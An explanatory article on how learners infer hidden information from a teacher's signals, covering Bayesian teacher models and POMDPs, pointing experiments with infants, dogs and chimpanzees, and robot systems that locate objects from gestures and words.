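# Learning from demonstration and instruction: how a learner acquires hidden information from a teacher's signals

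## What a learner must find out, and how another's signal can tell it

In learning from demonstration and instruction, one agent, the learner, acquires information it lacks from what another agent, the teacher, does or says. The teacher need not intend to teach. An infant who follows a pointing finger to a toy learns in this way, and so does a traveller who follows the crowd through an unfamiliar station, or a robot that watches a person load a dishwasher. Psychologists, animal behaviour researchers, roboticists and economists have all studied the problem, often separately, and much of their work relies on the same reasoning. The learner uses a signal, meaning anything the teacher does that the learner observes and draws on, to infer something it cannot observe.

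In a simple example, a learner must find a piece of food hidden under one of two upturned cups. Someone hid the food while the learner was out of the room, and a helper stayed and watched. When the learner returns, the helper points to the left cup. The learner may then lift one cup and eat any food under it. Experimenters have played versions of this game with children, dogs and chimpanzees, and it is small enough to do all the arithmetic by hand.

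### Three things that can be hidden

The location of the food is a hidden state, a fact about the present situation that the learner cannot observe. The food may be under the other cup on the next round, so the learner has to find out again.

Task structure is the task's goal, its rewards or the correct order of its steps. A learner who can clearly see the food could still be ignorant of this structure. For example, the experimenter might give a bigger prize for lifting the empty cup, or reward only those who lift the right-hand cup and then the left. Once learned, task structure stays useful from round to round.

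A learner may also not know what its actions will do. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, give an example with a box that has two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. Button A may be the cause, or button B, or the light may need both. If Bob pressed at random, the three explanations remain equally likely, at 1/3 each. Suppose instead the learner knows that Bob understands the box and wants the light on. If the light needs both buttons, Bob has to press both. If it needs only A, he could press A or press both, and the calculation gives each option a probability of 1/2. The same applies to B. The double press is therefore twice as likely if the light needs both buttons as if it needs only one, so the probability that it needs both rises to 1/2, and the other two explanations fall to 1/4 each. (If a second press takes effort, a knowing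 Bob would rarely make it without need, and the inference would be stronger.) Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum had tested this with adults in 2009. Participants concluded that the light needed both buttons when they watched a knowledgeable person press both, but stayed unsure when the person didn't know how the box worked.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard way to write such problems down is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four ingredients, and the cups supply all of them:

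- a set of states, here "food on the left" and "food on the right", plus a state for when the game is over;
- a set of actions, here "lift left" and "lift right";
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action (lifting either cup ends the game);
- a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number saying how good it is (1 for lifting the cup with the food, 0 for the other).

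A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. In an MDP the agent always sees which state it is in, so it can solve the two-cup MDP by lifting the cup with the food.

The learner faces a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which has the same four ingredients plus a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is in each state. The agent no longer sees the state, so it keeps a belief, a probability for every state, which it revises as observations come in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise. An agent that starts out equally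 unsure among the three plain squares steps east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth square rises to 0.74, so it has worked out roughly where it is from two identical observations.

In this notation, the three kinds of hidden information are the state (the location of the food), R (what the task rewards) and T (how actions work). A modeller can include an unknown R or T in the state and treat the whole problem as a single POMDP. This is correct, but the resulting POMDP is often too large to solve.

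POMDPs also treat actions that change the world and actions that gather information alike. For example, the learner might have a third option, which is to peek under one cup for a penalty of 0.2. Lifting a cup blindly earns 0.5 on average, while peeking first and then lifting the correct cup earns 0.8, so a learner on its own should peek. A helper's pointing can inform the learner at a smaller penalty, provided the learner knows how far to trust it.

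### What a pointing finger is worth

Write s for the state and u for the signal. The probability that both occur can be split in two ways, as P(u | s) P(s) or as P(s | u) P(u). Setting these equal and dividing by P(u) gives Bayes' rule:

P(s | u) = P(u | s) P(s) / P(u)

P(s) is the learner's belief before the signal, and P(s | u) is its belief afterwards. P(u) is the sum of P(u | s) P(s) over all the states, and it only makes the new beliefs add up to 1. How the signal changes the learner's belief depends on P(u | s), the teacher model, which is the learner's assumption about how likely each signal is given each possible hidden fact.

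Suppose the learner starts out thinking the two cups are equally likely to have the food, and assumes the helper points to the correct cup 90% of the time. If the helper points left, the prior probability times the likelihood of that signal is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the left cup and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the right. The learner's probability that the food is in the left cup is therefore 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

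Suppose instead that the learner thinks there is an even chance that the helper never saw the food and is pointing at random. In *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, Jiang, Stacy and colleagues (2021) handle such cases in general by averaging, for each state of the world, over what the teacher might believe, weighting each belief by its probability in that state. With food on the left, the helper points left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. With food on the right, it points left with probability 0.3. The learner's belief in the left cup now rises only to 0.7.

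The finger made the same gesture in both cases. A learner who believes the prize is under the left cup with probability 0.9 should lift that cup at once, since doing so earns 0.9 on average and peeking earns 0.8, while a learner who puts the probability at 0.7 should peek first. The learner's model of the teacher determines how much a signal is worth and, in this case, what the learner should do.

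A learner can even reverse a misleading signal. A helper who points to the wrong cup 90% of the time is as informative as an honest one if the learner knows this, because the learner's belief in the indicated cup then falls to 0.1. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) hid a sweet under one of two cups, let an informant look under both, and had a puppet warn the child that the informant was a big liar. Four-year-olds tended to choose the cup the informant had not pointed to. Three-year-olds already trusted the word of a kind informant over that of a mean one, but did not yet see that a liar's statement was false.

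A learner can also work out who is reliable without being told. Suppose that on one round the learner sees where the food went, and the helper, who might be ignorant, points to the right place. The chance that this helper knows where the food is rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the chance that its next point is right rises from 0.7 to 0.76. A wrong point would have cut the first chance to 0.17. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) uses this principle to model children's trust. The modelled learner jointly infers the right name for an object, whether the informant knows it, and whether the informant wants to help. The model reproduced the choices of four-year-olds across four sets of experiments. In some of these, children heard informants name familiar things such as a ball or a shoe, sometimes wrongly, and then chose whom to ask about a new object. To fit the children's choices,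 the model needed a mild initial bias, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards thinking people knowledgeable and helpful.

### A teacher that usually does the sensible thing

For one pointing gesture, the learner could get the 90% by counting. That fails for a teacher who drives across a city or cooks a meal, because hardly any sequence of actions occurs twice. The learner then needs a rule that produces the probabilities from what the teacher wants. By far the most common one makes the teacher Boltzmann-rational:

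π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value to the teacher of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ that the teacher could have taken. Better actions are more likely, and the odds between any two actions depend on the difference between their values, so mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than those that lose little. The temperature λ sets how noisy the teacher's choices are. As λ shrinks towards zero, the teacher always takes the best action, and as λ grows, its choices approach pure chance.

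If pointing to the right cup is worth 1 to the helper and pointing to the wrong one is worth 0, a temperature λ of about 0.46 makes the helper right 90% of the time. At λ = 1 the helper is right 73% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 it points to the wrong cup about once in 22,000 tries.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists and computer scientists arrived at the Boltzmann-rational formula in different ways. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them but respond to passing influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a certain bell-like distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational from outside. Computer scientists get the same probabilities by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, add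 a derivation from an agent that settles for nearly the best option. They also show that the formula applies to many kinds of signal. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, an instruction is a choice among sentences, and switching a robot off is a choice because the person could have left it running. The learner has to know what the options were, because a helper who can only point left, with their right arm in a sling, conveys nothing by doing so.

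People procrastinate and misjudge odds in regular ways, so their mistakes are not random noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) partly addresses this objection by showing that a noisy-rational model can approximate many of these systematic biases well enough if the learner estimates the noise level from data. Overestimating how rational the person is did the most damage. In the extreme case, a learner that assumes its teacher never errs gives the true state a probability of zero after the teacher's first mistake, and no later evidence can raise it.

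### Copy, or work out why

Suppose the helper reaches for the left cup instead of pointing. The learner can copy the action and reach for the left cup. Behavioural cloning does this by training a policy to output the teacher's action in each observed situation. The learner can also infer that the goal is to get food. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this kind of inference by looking for the reward function that would explain the behaviour. The learner can infer the state, reasoning that the helper likes food and saw where it went, so the food is on the left. Or it can interpret the reach as a message and ask why the helper chose to do that in front of the learner.

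Copying is the simplest response, though a learner on the opposite side of the table who copies "reach left" will lift the wrong cup. The other responses need assumptions, and they can interfere with each other. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes how a learner can infer both an agent's goal and the state of the world from actions alone, when the agent knows the state. The method scores every combination of goal and state by how well it predicts the actions. With the cups there are four combinations, and a reach to the left fits "wants the food, food on the left" and "wants the empty cup, food on the right" equally well. If the learner has no idea which cup the helper wants, its belief that the food is on the left stays at 0.5. But if it later learns either the goal or the location, the reach gives it good evidence about the other. If it was already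 80% sure that the helper wants food, and the helper reaches correctly nine times in ten, its belief that the food is on the left rises to 0.74.

### Learning without direct reward

In all these cases the learner gets no score that shows which belief is right. The food under the cup can't guide the learner's decision, because it comes only after the learner has decided and used its one lift. Reward may still have shaped the learner's ability to read signals, through evolution, upbringing or training.

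In *The SocialAI School* (2023), researchers trained small simulated agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) in worlds where a peer points to the correct one of two objects, such as boxes. The agents learned to go where the peer pointed, without needing new rewards for each new location. In a separate world without a peer, they learned to use a door. But they failed when a peer pointed to one of two doors. Reward had evidently taught them how to respond when a peer pointed to the kinds of objects used in the pointing tasks, but not what pointing is for.

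### What the learner has to assume about the teacher

Every inference from a signal rests on assumptions about what the teacher can see, what it wants, how reliably it acts and whether it intends to inform the learner.

A teacher's behaviour can reveal no more than the teacher can see. Even some animals seem to take this into account. In *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following* (Catala, Mang and colleagues, 2017), the 16 dogs tested preferred to follow the pointing of a person who had watched someone hide the food.

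The meaning of a teacher's signal depends on what the teacher wants. A helper whose job is to collect empty cups, for example, will reach for a cup that has no food in it. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* argues more generally that a learner choosing whom to follow must know or be able to infer what the others value, and cites evidence that children recognise by around 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own.

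Reliability is λ in the Boltzmann formula, or the 90% in the cups example. It is separate from knowledge, since a helper can know where the food is and still gesture carelessly.

Whether the teacher means to inform can matter even when the signal carries no new observation. Jiang and colleagues simulated a hunter looking for a monster on a small grid. The hunter can smell the monster, imperfectly, from neighbouring squares, and each step carries a penalty. A guide who sees the whole grid can help only by pointing at a stench that the hunter has just smelled. One kind of hunter ignored the pointing. Another treated it as a second whiff of the same stench. A third considered why a helpful guide would point at that stench, and it scored higher on average than either of the others. The researchers add that this advantage disappears when the penalty is very small or very large, because the guide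 then has no useful help to give. This claim is less certain, because their test found no significant effect of the penalty on the advantage. The guide was also programmed to point exactly as the third hunter assumed a helpful guide would, so the hunter's assumption was guaranteed to be correct.

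## Hidden food and a pointing finger: infants, dogs and chimpanzees

Psychologists call the two-cup game the object-choice task. An experimenter plays the helper, and some versions use more than two containers or a toy instead of food. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, reviewed nearly two decades of these experiments on dogs and nonhuman primates, covering 2,534 animals. The task is useful because the learner lacks only one piece of information, the food's location. The animal wants the food and knows how to get it, but the containers look alike, so the experimenter's signal is its only clue.

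Moore, Call and Tomasello (2015) explain in *Production and Comprehension of Gestures between Orang-Utans* that understanding the signal takes two steps. The learner has to work out what the finger indicates and why someone would indicate it. Chimpanzees readily follow a person's gaze to a distant object, and may fetch it if it is food. But an upturned cup is of no interest in itself, so the learner has a reason to lift it only if it connects the pointing with the hidden food.

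A learner could make that connection without any idea of what the experimenter intends. The Bayesian calculation for the two cups requires only an estimate of how often the pointing is right, which an animal might learn from experience. Success therefore shows that the learner uses the signal, but not how the learner interprets it.

### Smell, luck and the nearness of the hand

An animal can also find the food without using the signal. With two containers, a guess is right half the time, and an animal that only guesses will still get 10 or more out of 12 right about 2% of the time. Experimenters therefore run many trials and switch the food between sides so that an animal that always goes left gains no advantage. But if every correct choice earns food, the animal may learn to follow the signal during the experiment. Researchers check for this by comparing early trials with late ones, or by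 counting only each animal's first trial.

Dogs might find the food by smell. In *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice* (Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues, 2011), the experimenter handled food with tongs to keep the smell off her hands. A more general check is to hide the food in the same way but weaken or remove the signal. Animals that still find the food must be relying on smell or some other clue.

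A subtler problem is that a finger a few centimetres from a cup draws attention to that cup, so an animal may go there without noticing where the finger points. To prevent this, experimenters can sit midway between the cups and point from a distance, sometimes with the arm across the body so that the hand does not stick out on the correct side.

In 1997, Povinelli and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees were responding to the nearness of the hand (described in Mattos and Hinzen, 2015, *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*). They trained seven chimpanzees to find a treat by following a pointing finger. When the experimenter then pointed from further away, five of the seven dropped from perfect scores to chance. In a follow-up, the experimenter stood close to the wrong box while pointing to the right one, and all seven chose the box nearest the experimenter. When the fingertip was equally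 far from both boxes, they chose at random. Three-year-old children made no mistakes from the first trial onwards. The chimpanzees had learned a rule that didn't depend on the finger's direction and that worked in training because the hand was always near the treat.

### Infants and dogs

Babies begin to look where someone is pointing at about six months, according to Clark and colleagues, and from about 12 months they can use pointing to find a hidden object. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, cite success rates of 64% at 14 months and 77% at 18 months. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which two-year-olds used an adult's pointing but did no better than chance when another two-year-old pointed. The children may have trusted their peers less or paid them less attention.

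Pet dogs follow pointing well, often from the first trial. Young puppies can do it too, while untrained wolves do poorly, so many researchers have concluded that dogs acquired the skill through domestication.

It is less clear what dogs think pointing means. Scheider and colleagues tested 48 pet dogs, some of which saw an experimenter point to an empty spot on the floor. Dogs that had just found food in the room searched for longer than those that had not. They also searched more when the experimenter said "there!" in a high, friendly voice, and were more likely to sit or lie down when the voice was stern. So dogs respond to context, but they may still treat pointing as an order about where to go. In the object-choice task, a dog that obeys such an order finds the food as reliably as one that understands where the food is.

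### The chimpanzees' poor record

In most experiments, chimpanzees have failed to use a pointing finger to find hidden food. *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) describes a series of these failures, including some where the hiding places were two metres apart and the direction of the finger should have been obvious.

Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, tested pointing without hidden food. They placed two everyday objects, such as a rope and a piece of hose, where the animal could see and reach them and the experimenter could not. The experimenter pointed to one, asked for it, and gave the animal food for handing it over. A chimpanzee could no longer fail by thinking the finger referred to the cup rather than the food inside,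 and the experimenter had an obvious reason to point.

The 32 dogs chose correctly in 11.16 of 16 trials on average. The 20 chimpanzees averaged 8.15, almost exactly chance. They handed over the object they had picked about 96% of the time, so they evidently understood the exchange. On the first trial, 24 of the 32 dogs and 9 of the 20 chimpanzees chose correctly, so the dogs had not learned the rule during the test. But only nine dogs individually did better than chance. Half of the dogs had a barrier between them and the experimenter, as the chimpanzees did. These dogs averaged 10.13 correct choices, and the others averaged 12.18.

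Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, thought the comparison unfair. Owners had volunteered 73 dogs, but 41 dropped out because they would not fetch or lost interest. Of the remaining 32, 27 belonged to working breeds, and 14 of those were retrievers or retriever crosses. Hopkins and colleagues ran a different test with 35 chimpanzees at a research centre in the United States. Each chimpanzee had to put a small stone into whichever of two tubes the experimenter pointed to. The chimpanzees averaged 66% correct in their first session of 20 trials, and 11 individually beat chance. When the experimenters added a third tube, which lowered chance to about a third, the 30 chimpanzees that had mastered two tubes averaged 71% correct in their first session.

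These chimpanzees clearly used the signal, but perhaps not its direction. The experimenter's fingertip was only 5 to 10 cm from the near end of the tube (and 25 to 30 cm from the end where the stone went in), so they could have succeeded by going to where the hand was. They had also practised with a single tube for an unrecorded number of sessions beforehand, and they earned food for every correct choice.

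### Three explanations

Tomasello, Call and Gluckman (1997), in *Comprehension of novel communicative signs by apes and human children*, proposed that apes do not understand that someone is trying to inform them. Instead, an ape treats a sign only as a cue that predicts something, as dark clouds predict rain. In their study, apes did worse than young children with unfamiliar signs, despite having three times as many trials with each sign. *When apes point the finger* (2013) describes a contrast that supports this proposal. Chimpanzees ignore a helper's pointing, but when they are competing with a person for food, they use the person's failed attempt to reach it, even though the two gestures look much alike. If apes fail because they do not understand helpfulness, making a helpful gesture more noticeable should not help them much.

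Melis and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees looking for food pay little attention to anyone who isn't a rival. That would also explain why chimpanzees use a competitor's reach to find food. If so, they should also use a helper's pointing successfully once something makes them attend to the helper.

Clark and colleagues argue that most captive apes have had too little experience of people. If so, upbringing should matter more than species, but the evidence on upbringing is mixed. Apes raised among people do better than apes raised in institutions, and shelter dogs and laboratory-bred dogs do worse than pets. However, Kirchhofer and colleagues found no difference between chimpanzees reared by their mothers and those reared in a nursery, and a 2022 study of 138 chimpanzees, cited by Melis and colleagues, also found no effect of rearing. Clark and colleagues also say that researchers have tended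 to test primates behind a barrier with the containers close together, and dogs in the open with the containers further apart, so the usual comparison cannot show what domestication did.

### Calling a chimpanzee by name

To test the attention account, Melis and colleagues worked with nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They hid tools instead of food. The chimpanzees needed a rake and a pushing tool to get grapes out of an apparatus, and the experimenters put both tools in one of two closed boxes, 150 cm apart. The chimpanzee came in, picked up a key that lay equally far from both boxes, and used it to open one of them. The key then stayed in the lock, so a wrong choice ended the trial. If the tools were inside, the chimpanzee passed the rake to the experimenter, who pushed the grapes onto a small platform, and the chimpanzee used the pushing tool to tilt the platform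 and get the grapes.

The experimenter squatted midway between the boxes and always looked at the correct one, with the body turned slightly towards it. The other signals differed between three conditions, and each chimpanzee had 12 trials per condition. The food grunts imitated the sounds chimpanzees make over food.

| Signals besides gaze and body direction | Correct choices | Chimpanzees with at least 10 of 12 right |
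|---|---|---|
| Pointing, the chimpanzee's name and food grunts | 73% | 3 of 9 |
| Pointing without sounds | 53% | 1 of 9 |
| Food grunts without pointing or name | 46% | 0 of 9 |

(The individual scores in the top row add up to 78 out of 108, which is closer to 72%.)

The group scored above chance only with the combination of pointing, name and grunts. Smell is an unlikely explanation, because the tools would have smelled the same in all three conditions. The experimenter pointed from a distance with the arm across the body, so the hand was not next to the correct box. Scores did not detectably improve over the trials, which suggests that the chimpanzees weren't learning the rule as they went.

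Individual scores varied widely. With the full set of signals, a chimpanzee called Medina got all 12 right, Indi got 11, Pasa got 10, three others got 9, and Namukisa got only 4. Melis and colleagues count the three that got 9 as individually above chance on a one-tailed test, but this looks like a mistake, since guessing gives 9 or more out of 12 about 7% of the time and the usual limit is 5%. The group result still holds, because if all nine animals had been guessing, six or more of them would have reached 9 only about once in 100,000 experiments. Indi also scored 11 with silent pointing, so he did not need the sounds. He had taken part in the 2012 comparison with dogs, in which no chimpanzee scored above chance.

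The result makes it hard to maintain that ordinary chimpanzees cannot use a helpful point, and it is what the attention account predicted. It is weaker evidence that attention was the reason, because the experimenters recorded which box each chimpanzee opened but not how much it looked at the person. The sounds may also have done more than attract attention. The chimpanzee may have understood from its name that the pointing was meant for it, and from the grunts that food was involved. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the name and the grunts, and they suggest testing pointing with each sound separately. Another useful test would combine pointing with a meaningless noise, such as a clap, which should work as well as the name if only attention matters.

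The condition without pointing also lacked the name, so the experiment cannot show whether a name and a gaze would have been enough.

Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees understand cooperative intentions once someone has their attention, but there is another possible explanation for their data. An attentive chimpanzee could follow the line of the arm because arms have led to good things before, which is the kind of predictive cue that Tomasello and colleagues had in mind in 1997. The experiment also cannot show how much experience of people matters. All nine animals were orphans or rescues from varied backgrounds living at the same sanctuary, and there was no comparison group with more or less human contact. The researchers describe the chimpanzees' contact with people as occasional, which at least suggests that a chimpanzee does not have to grow up in a human household to succeed.

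### Natural pedagogy

Adults often catch a baby's eye or call its name before showing it something. These signals are called ostensive cues because they mark what follows as communication meant for the learner. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely made them central to their theory of natural pedagogy, in which teaching and learning from teaching are a human adaptation.

Mattos and Hinzen divide the theory into three parts. Infants are sensitive to ostensive cues, such as eye contact. After such a cue, they expect the adult to refer to something, for example by pointing or looking. They also tend to apply what they then learn to the whole kind of thing, not just the object in front of them. If an adult catches a baby's eye, turns to a mushroom and grimaces, then according to the theory the baby is inclined to learn that mushrooms like this are nasty. An onlooker might conclude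 only that this adult dislikes this mushroom. The ostensive cue changes the baby's teacher model, because the baby now assumes that the adult chose the signal to inform.

Infants respond early to the cues themselves. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* (2024) summarises findings that newborns turn preferentially towards eye contact and that babies recognise the sound of their own name by four and a half months. At around six months, they followed an adult's gaze after hearing speech in the style people use with babies, but not in the style people use with adults.

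One objection is that these cues may only make infants more attentive. Experiments on whether eye contact helps infants follow a gaze have given mixed results. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* (2022) points out that actions directed at an object attract infants' attention to it even when nobody is communicating. So an infant who learns a new word after someone points may have linked the word to whatever it was looking at, without understanding that the person was referring to something. In an eye-tracking study that Melis and colleagues cite, other attention-getters helped chimpanzees follow a gaze about as well as ostensive cues did, which raises the same doubt about apes.

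Dogs seem to follow pointing better after eye contact, which challenges the claim that only humans have this capacity. Mattos and Hinzen reply that dogs may just be looking for whatever the person wants them to find, and that only infants expect to learn something about a kind of thing.

Mattos and Hinzen's own objection to the theory concerns language. Csibra and Gergely hold that natural pedagogy is independent of language and may be older. Mattos and Hinzen think that natural pedagogy and language are a single capacity, and cite a review of 25 studies in which children who pointed more went on to speak more. But that correlation could also arise if pointing simply gives children more chances to hear the names of things. They also argue that very young children can learn only general facts about kinds from communication, until they begin to combine gestures and words that carry different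 information, such as pointing at a dog and saying "go". This is hard to reconcile with the object-choice task, in which one-year-olds use a pointing finger to learn where a particular toy is at that moment.

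## A robot sent to find an object by words and a pointing arm

In the object-choice task, the learner sees a few containers and picks one. A household robot faces a harder version of this task when someone says "bring me the mug" and points across the room. There may be several mugs, the arm may point between two of them, and the right one may be behind the sofa. The person is the teacher, and the robot is a learner that doesn't know which mug the person means or where it is.

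He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, built a system that works this out with explicit probabilities, treating the search as a POMDP.

### What the robot knows and what it can do

The state consists of the robot's position and heading and the target's location. The robot also has a map of the obstacles. He and colleagues describe two kinds of uncertainty, about which object the person means and about where it is, but uncertainty about the target's location covers both. If the robot can see two mugs and doesn't know which one the person wants, it is unsure which of two places holds the target. If it has not seen a mug yet, its belief is spread over every place where one could be.

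The robot can move forward or backward, turn left or right, look, or declare that it has found the target, which ends the search. Its movements always work as intended, and the target stays put. A correct declaration earns a reward, and every move or look carries a small penalty. The robot uses these values only for planning, and it gets no feedback during the search about whether it is getting closer. To choose an action, it simulates many possible action sequences from its current belief and takes the first step of a promising one.

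An observation combines what the camera detects, how the person points and what the person says. The robot needs a model of how likely each signal would be if the target were at a given place. In this model, the camera is most reliable for objects near the centre of its view and at a favourable distance, and its reliability decreases smoothly away from that region.

### The pointing cone and the words

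Some people point by lining up a hand with their eyes, some stretch out the whole arm, and some only lift a forearm. The system therefore draws three lines to the wrist, from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow, and averages their directions. The average becomes the central line of a cone that starts at the wrist, and the cone opens wider when the three lines disagree more. For a place at an angle θ from the central line, the likelihood of the gesture is

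P(gesture | s) = exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where σ is the width of the cone. A place on the central line scores 1, and a place σ degrees away scores 0.61.

For the words, the system first gives each candidate a similarity score κ, between 0 and 1, for how well it fits the description. It then computes

P(words | s) = ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) κ

Here ε₋ is the likelihood for an object that does not fit at all and ε₊ the likelihood for a perfect fit. Since ε₋ is above zero, a poor fit never rules an object out, which is sensible because people may call a mug a cup and speech recognisers make errors. The gesture formula has no such minimum. With a cone width of 15 degrees, an object 60 degrees off the line gets a likelihood of about 0.0003, so one badly misread gesture can outweigh almost any description.

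### Combining the signals

The system adds up the logarithms of the likelihoods:

log Z(o | s) = w_v log P(vision | s) + w_g log P(gesture | s) + w_l log P(words | s)

Z is the combined likelihood of the whole observation, and the three weights w control how much each signal counts. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, after raising each to the power of its weight. A weight of 1 counts a signal in full and a weight of 0 ignores it. The robot then updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

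b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states s updates the old belief to account for the action a. The sign ∝ means that the result is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a red mug lies 5 degrees off the pointing line and an orange one lies 20 degrees off. The cone width is 15 degrees, and gesture and words both have a weight of 1. The two mugs have equal prior probability, and the camera data fit both equally well. The gesture likelihoods are 0.95 for the red mug and 0.41 for the orange one, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. From the gesture alone, the robot would give the red mug a probability of 0.70.

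The person also says "the red mug". Let ε₋ be 0.1 and ε₊ be 0.9, and let the similarity score be 1 for the red mug and 0.25 for the orange one. The likelihoods are then 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2.3 to 1 by 3 gives 6.9 to 1, so the robot's belief in the red mug rises to about 0.87.

### When the errors are not independent

Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that errors in the pointing and the words are independent given the target, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. This is reasonable if a bent wrist throws off the pointing and a noisy microphone garbles the words. The assumption fails if the person has forgotten which mug is theirs, so they point at the wrong one and describe that one too.

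It also fails if the words only repeat the gesture, because it then counts the same evidence twice. He and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the connection between pointing and phrases such as "that one". If the words in the example had added nothing to the gesture, the correct belief would have stayed at 0.70. Smaller weights reduce the double counting. With both weights at one half, the belief is 0.72, but the designer has to know how much the signals overlap to choose such weights well.

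Looking repeatedly raises the same problem. A second look at the arm helps with camera noise, which varies from one look to the next, but not with any error in the person's aim, which stays the same. If the robot treated three looks at a motionless arm as independent evidence, odds of 2.3 to 1 would grow to 12 to 1, even though the robot had learned nothing more about what the person meant.

Pointing errors can also be systematic. In *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sassali and Pieters (2025) extended the line from shoulder to wrist until it met a table, then measured the distance from that point to the target. Their only tester, who was right-handed, missed by 3.0 to 3.3 cm on average with the right hand and by 6.4 to 6.7 cm with the left, and tended to overshoot distant targets. Results from one tester cannot show how people in general point,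 but even for this person, one cone width would not suit both hands, and widening the cone would not correct the overshoot.

### How well the search worked

He and colleagues first tested the cone on YouRefIt, a collection of 4,221 recorded examples of people pointing at things and describing them. They counted a success when the cone overlapped more than a quarter of the box drawn around the target. The cone succeeded in 89.0% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the line from eye to wrist, which they had widened to a fixed 15 degrees so that it could overlap the box. The mean error in direction was 14.4 degrees for the cone and 24.4 degrees for the line.

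The line from the shoulder did nearly as well as the cone, with 86.5% coverage and a directional error of 17.0 degrees, which means much of the improvement came from not relying on the eye. Directional error is a fairer measure than coverage, since a wide enough cone covers everything. An error of 14.4 degrees still misses an object two metres away by about half a metre, so in a cluttered room the robot needs the words as well.

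The system interprets the words by dividing the picture into numbered segments and asking GPT-4o which one fits the description. This method picked the right object 91.4% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an object detector that takes text as input.

They then simulated whole searches on grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, with distractors and obstacles.

| Signals from the person | Target found | Average steps |
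|---|---|---|
| Pointing and words | 89% | 77 |
| Words only | 71% | 96 |
| Pointing only | 62% | 123 |
| None | 48% | 162 |
| Wrong pointing | 17% | 91 |
| Wrong words | 9% | 96 |
| Conflicting signals | 2% | 59 |

The robot did much worse with wrong signals than with no signals. It also took fewer steps, so it seems to have settled on the wrong object and stopped searching. The model does not explicitly allow for the person being mistaken, so it gives the robot little basis for discounting a wrong signal.

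The figure for searches without signals depends heavily on the set-up. In a separate test, also without signals, the same planner found the target 96% of the time when it stored a probability for every possible location, but only 45% when it approximated those probabilities with a sample of guesses. The simulation also replaced the person with the system's own cone and word formulas, and a real person may not point or speak in ways that fit those formulas.

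He and colleagues ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and it completed the search, but they report this test only qualitatively, with no success rate. In a small grid world with three identical red cups, they measured how ten looks from one position changed the robot's belief about which cup was the target. Pointing and words together reduced the belief's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, by 61%, compared with 41% for pointing alone and 34% for words alone. Lower entropy means that the robot became more certain, though possibly of the wrong cup.

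### Drawing the ray on the picture

Other recent systems leave the inference to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. In *GIVE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted one such model, π0.5, to respond to gestures. Their software finds the joints of the person's hand and draws them on the camera image. If the person is pointing, it also draws a ray from the index finger across the image. A second model, Gemini, then describes the gesture and the next step in words. The description refers to the object only as "target object", so the robot has to identify it from the drawing.

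In the experiments, a person pointed to a peach, a mango or a carrot, waited for the robot to pick it up, and held out an open palm. The robot went for the right object in 26 of 30 trials and completed the handover in 24. Without the drawings and descriptions, π0.5 went for the right object in 14 trials and never completed the handover. Guessing would give the right object in about 10 trials.

Correct identification rose to 57% with only the hand joints drawn, to 70% with the ray added, and to 87% with the descriptions added as well. The last gain is five trials out of 30 and could be luck. The descriptions helped much more clearly with the handover, where success rose from 20% to 80%, because the robot had to recognise that the open palm called for a new action. The ray has no depth and extends the finger by a fixed factor, so it can point between two objects when the hand is far from the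 table.

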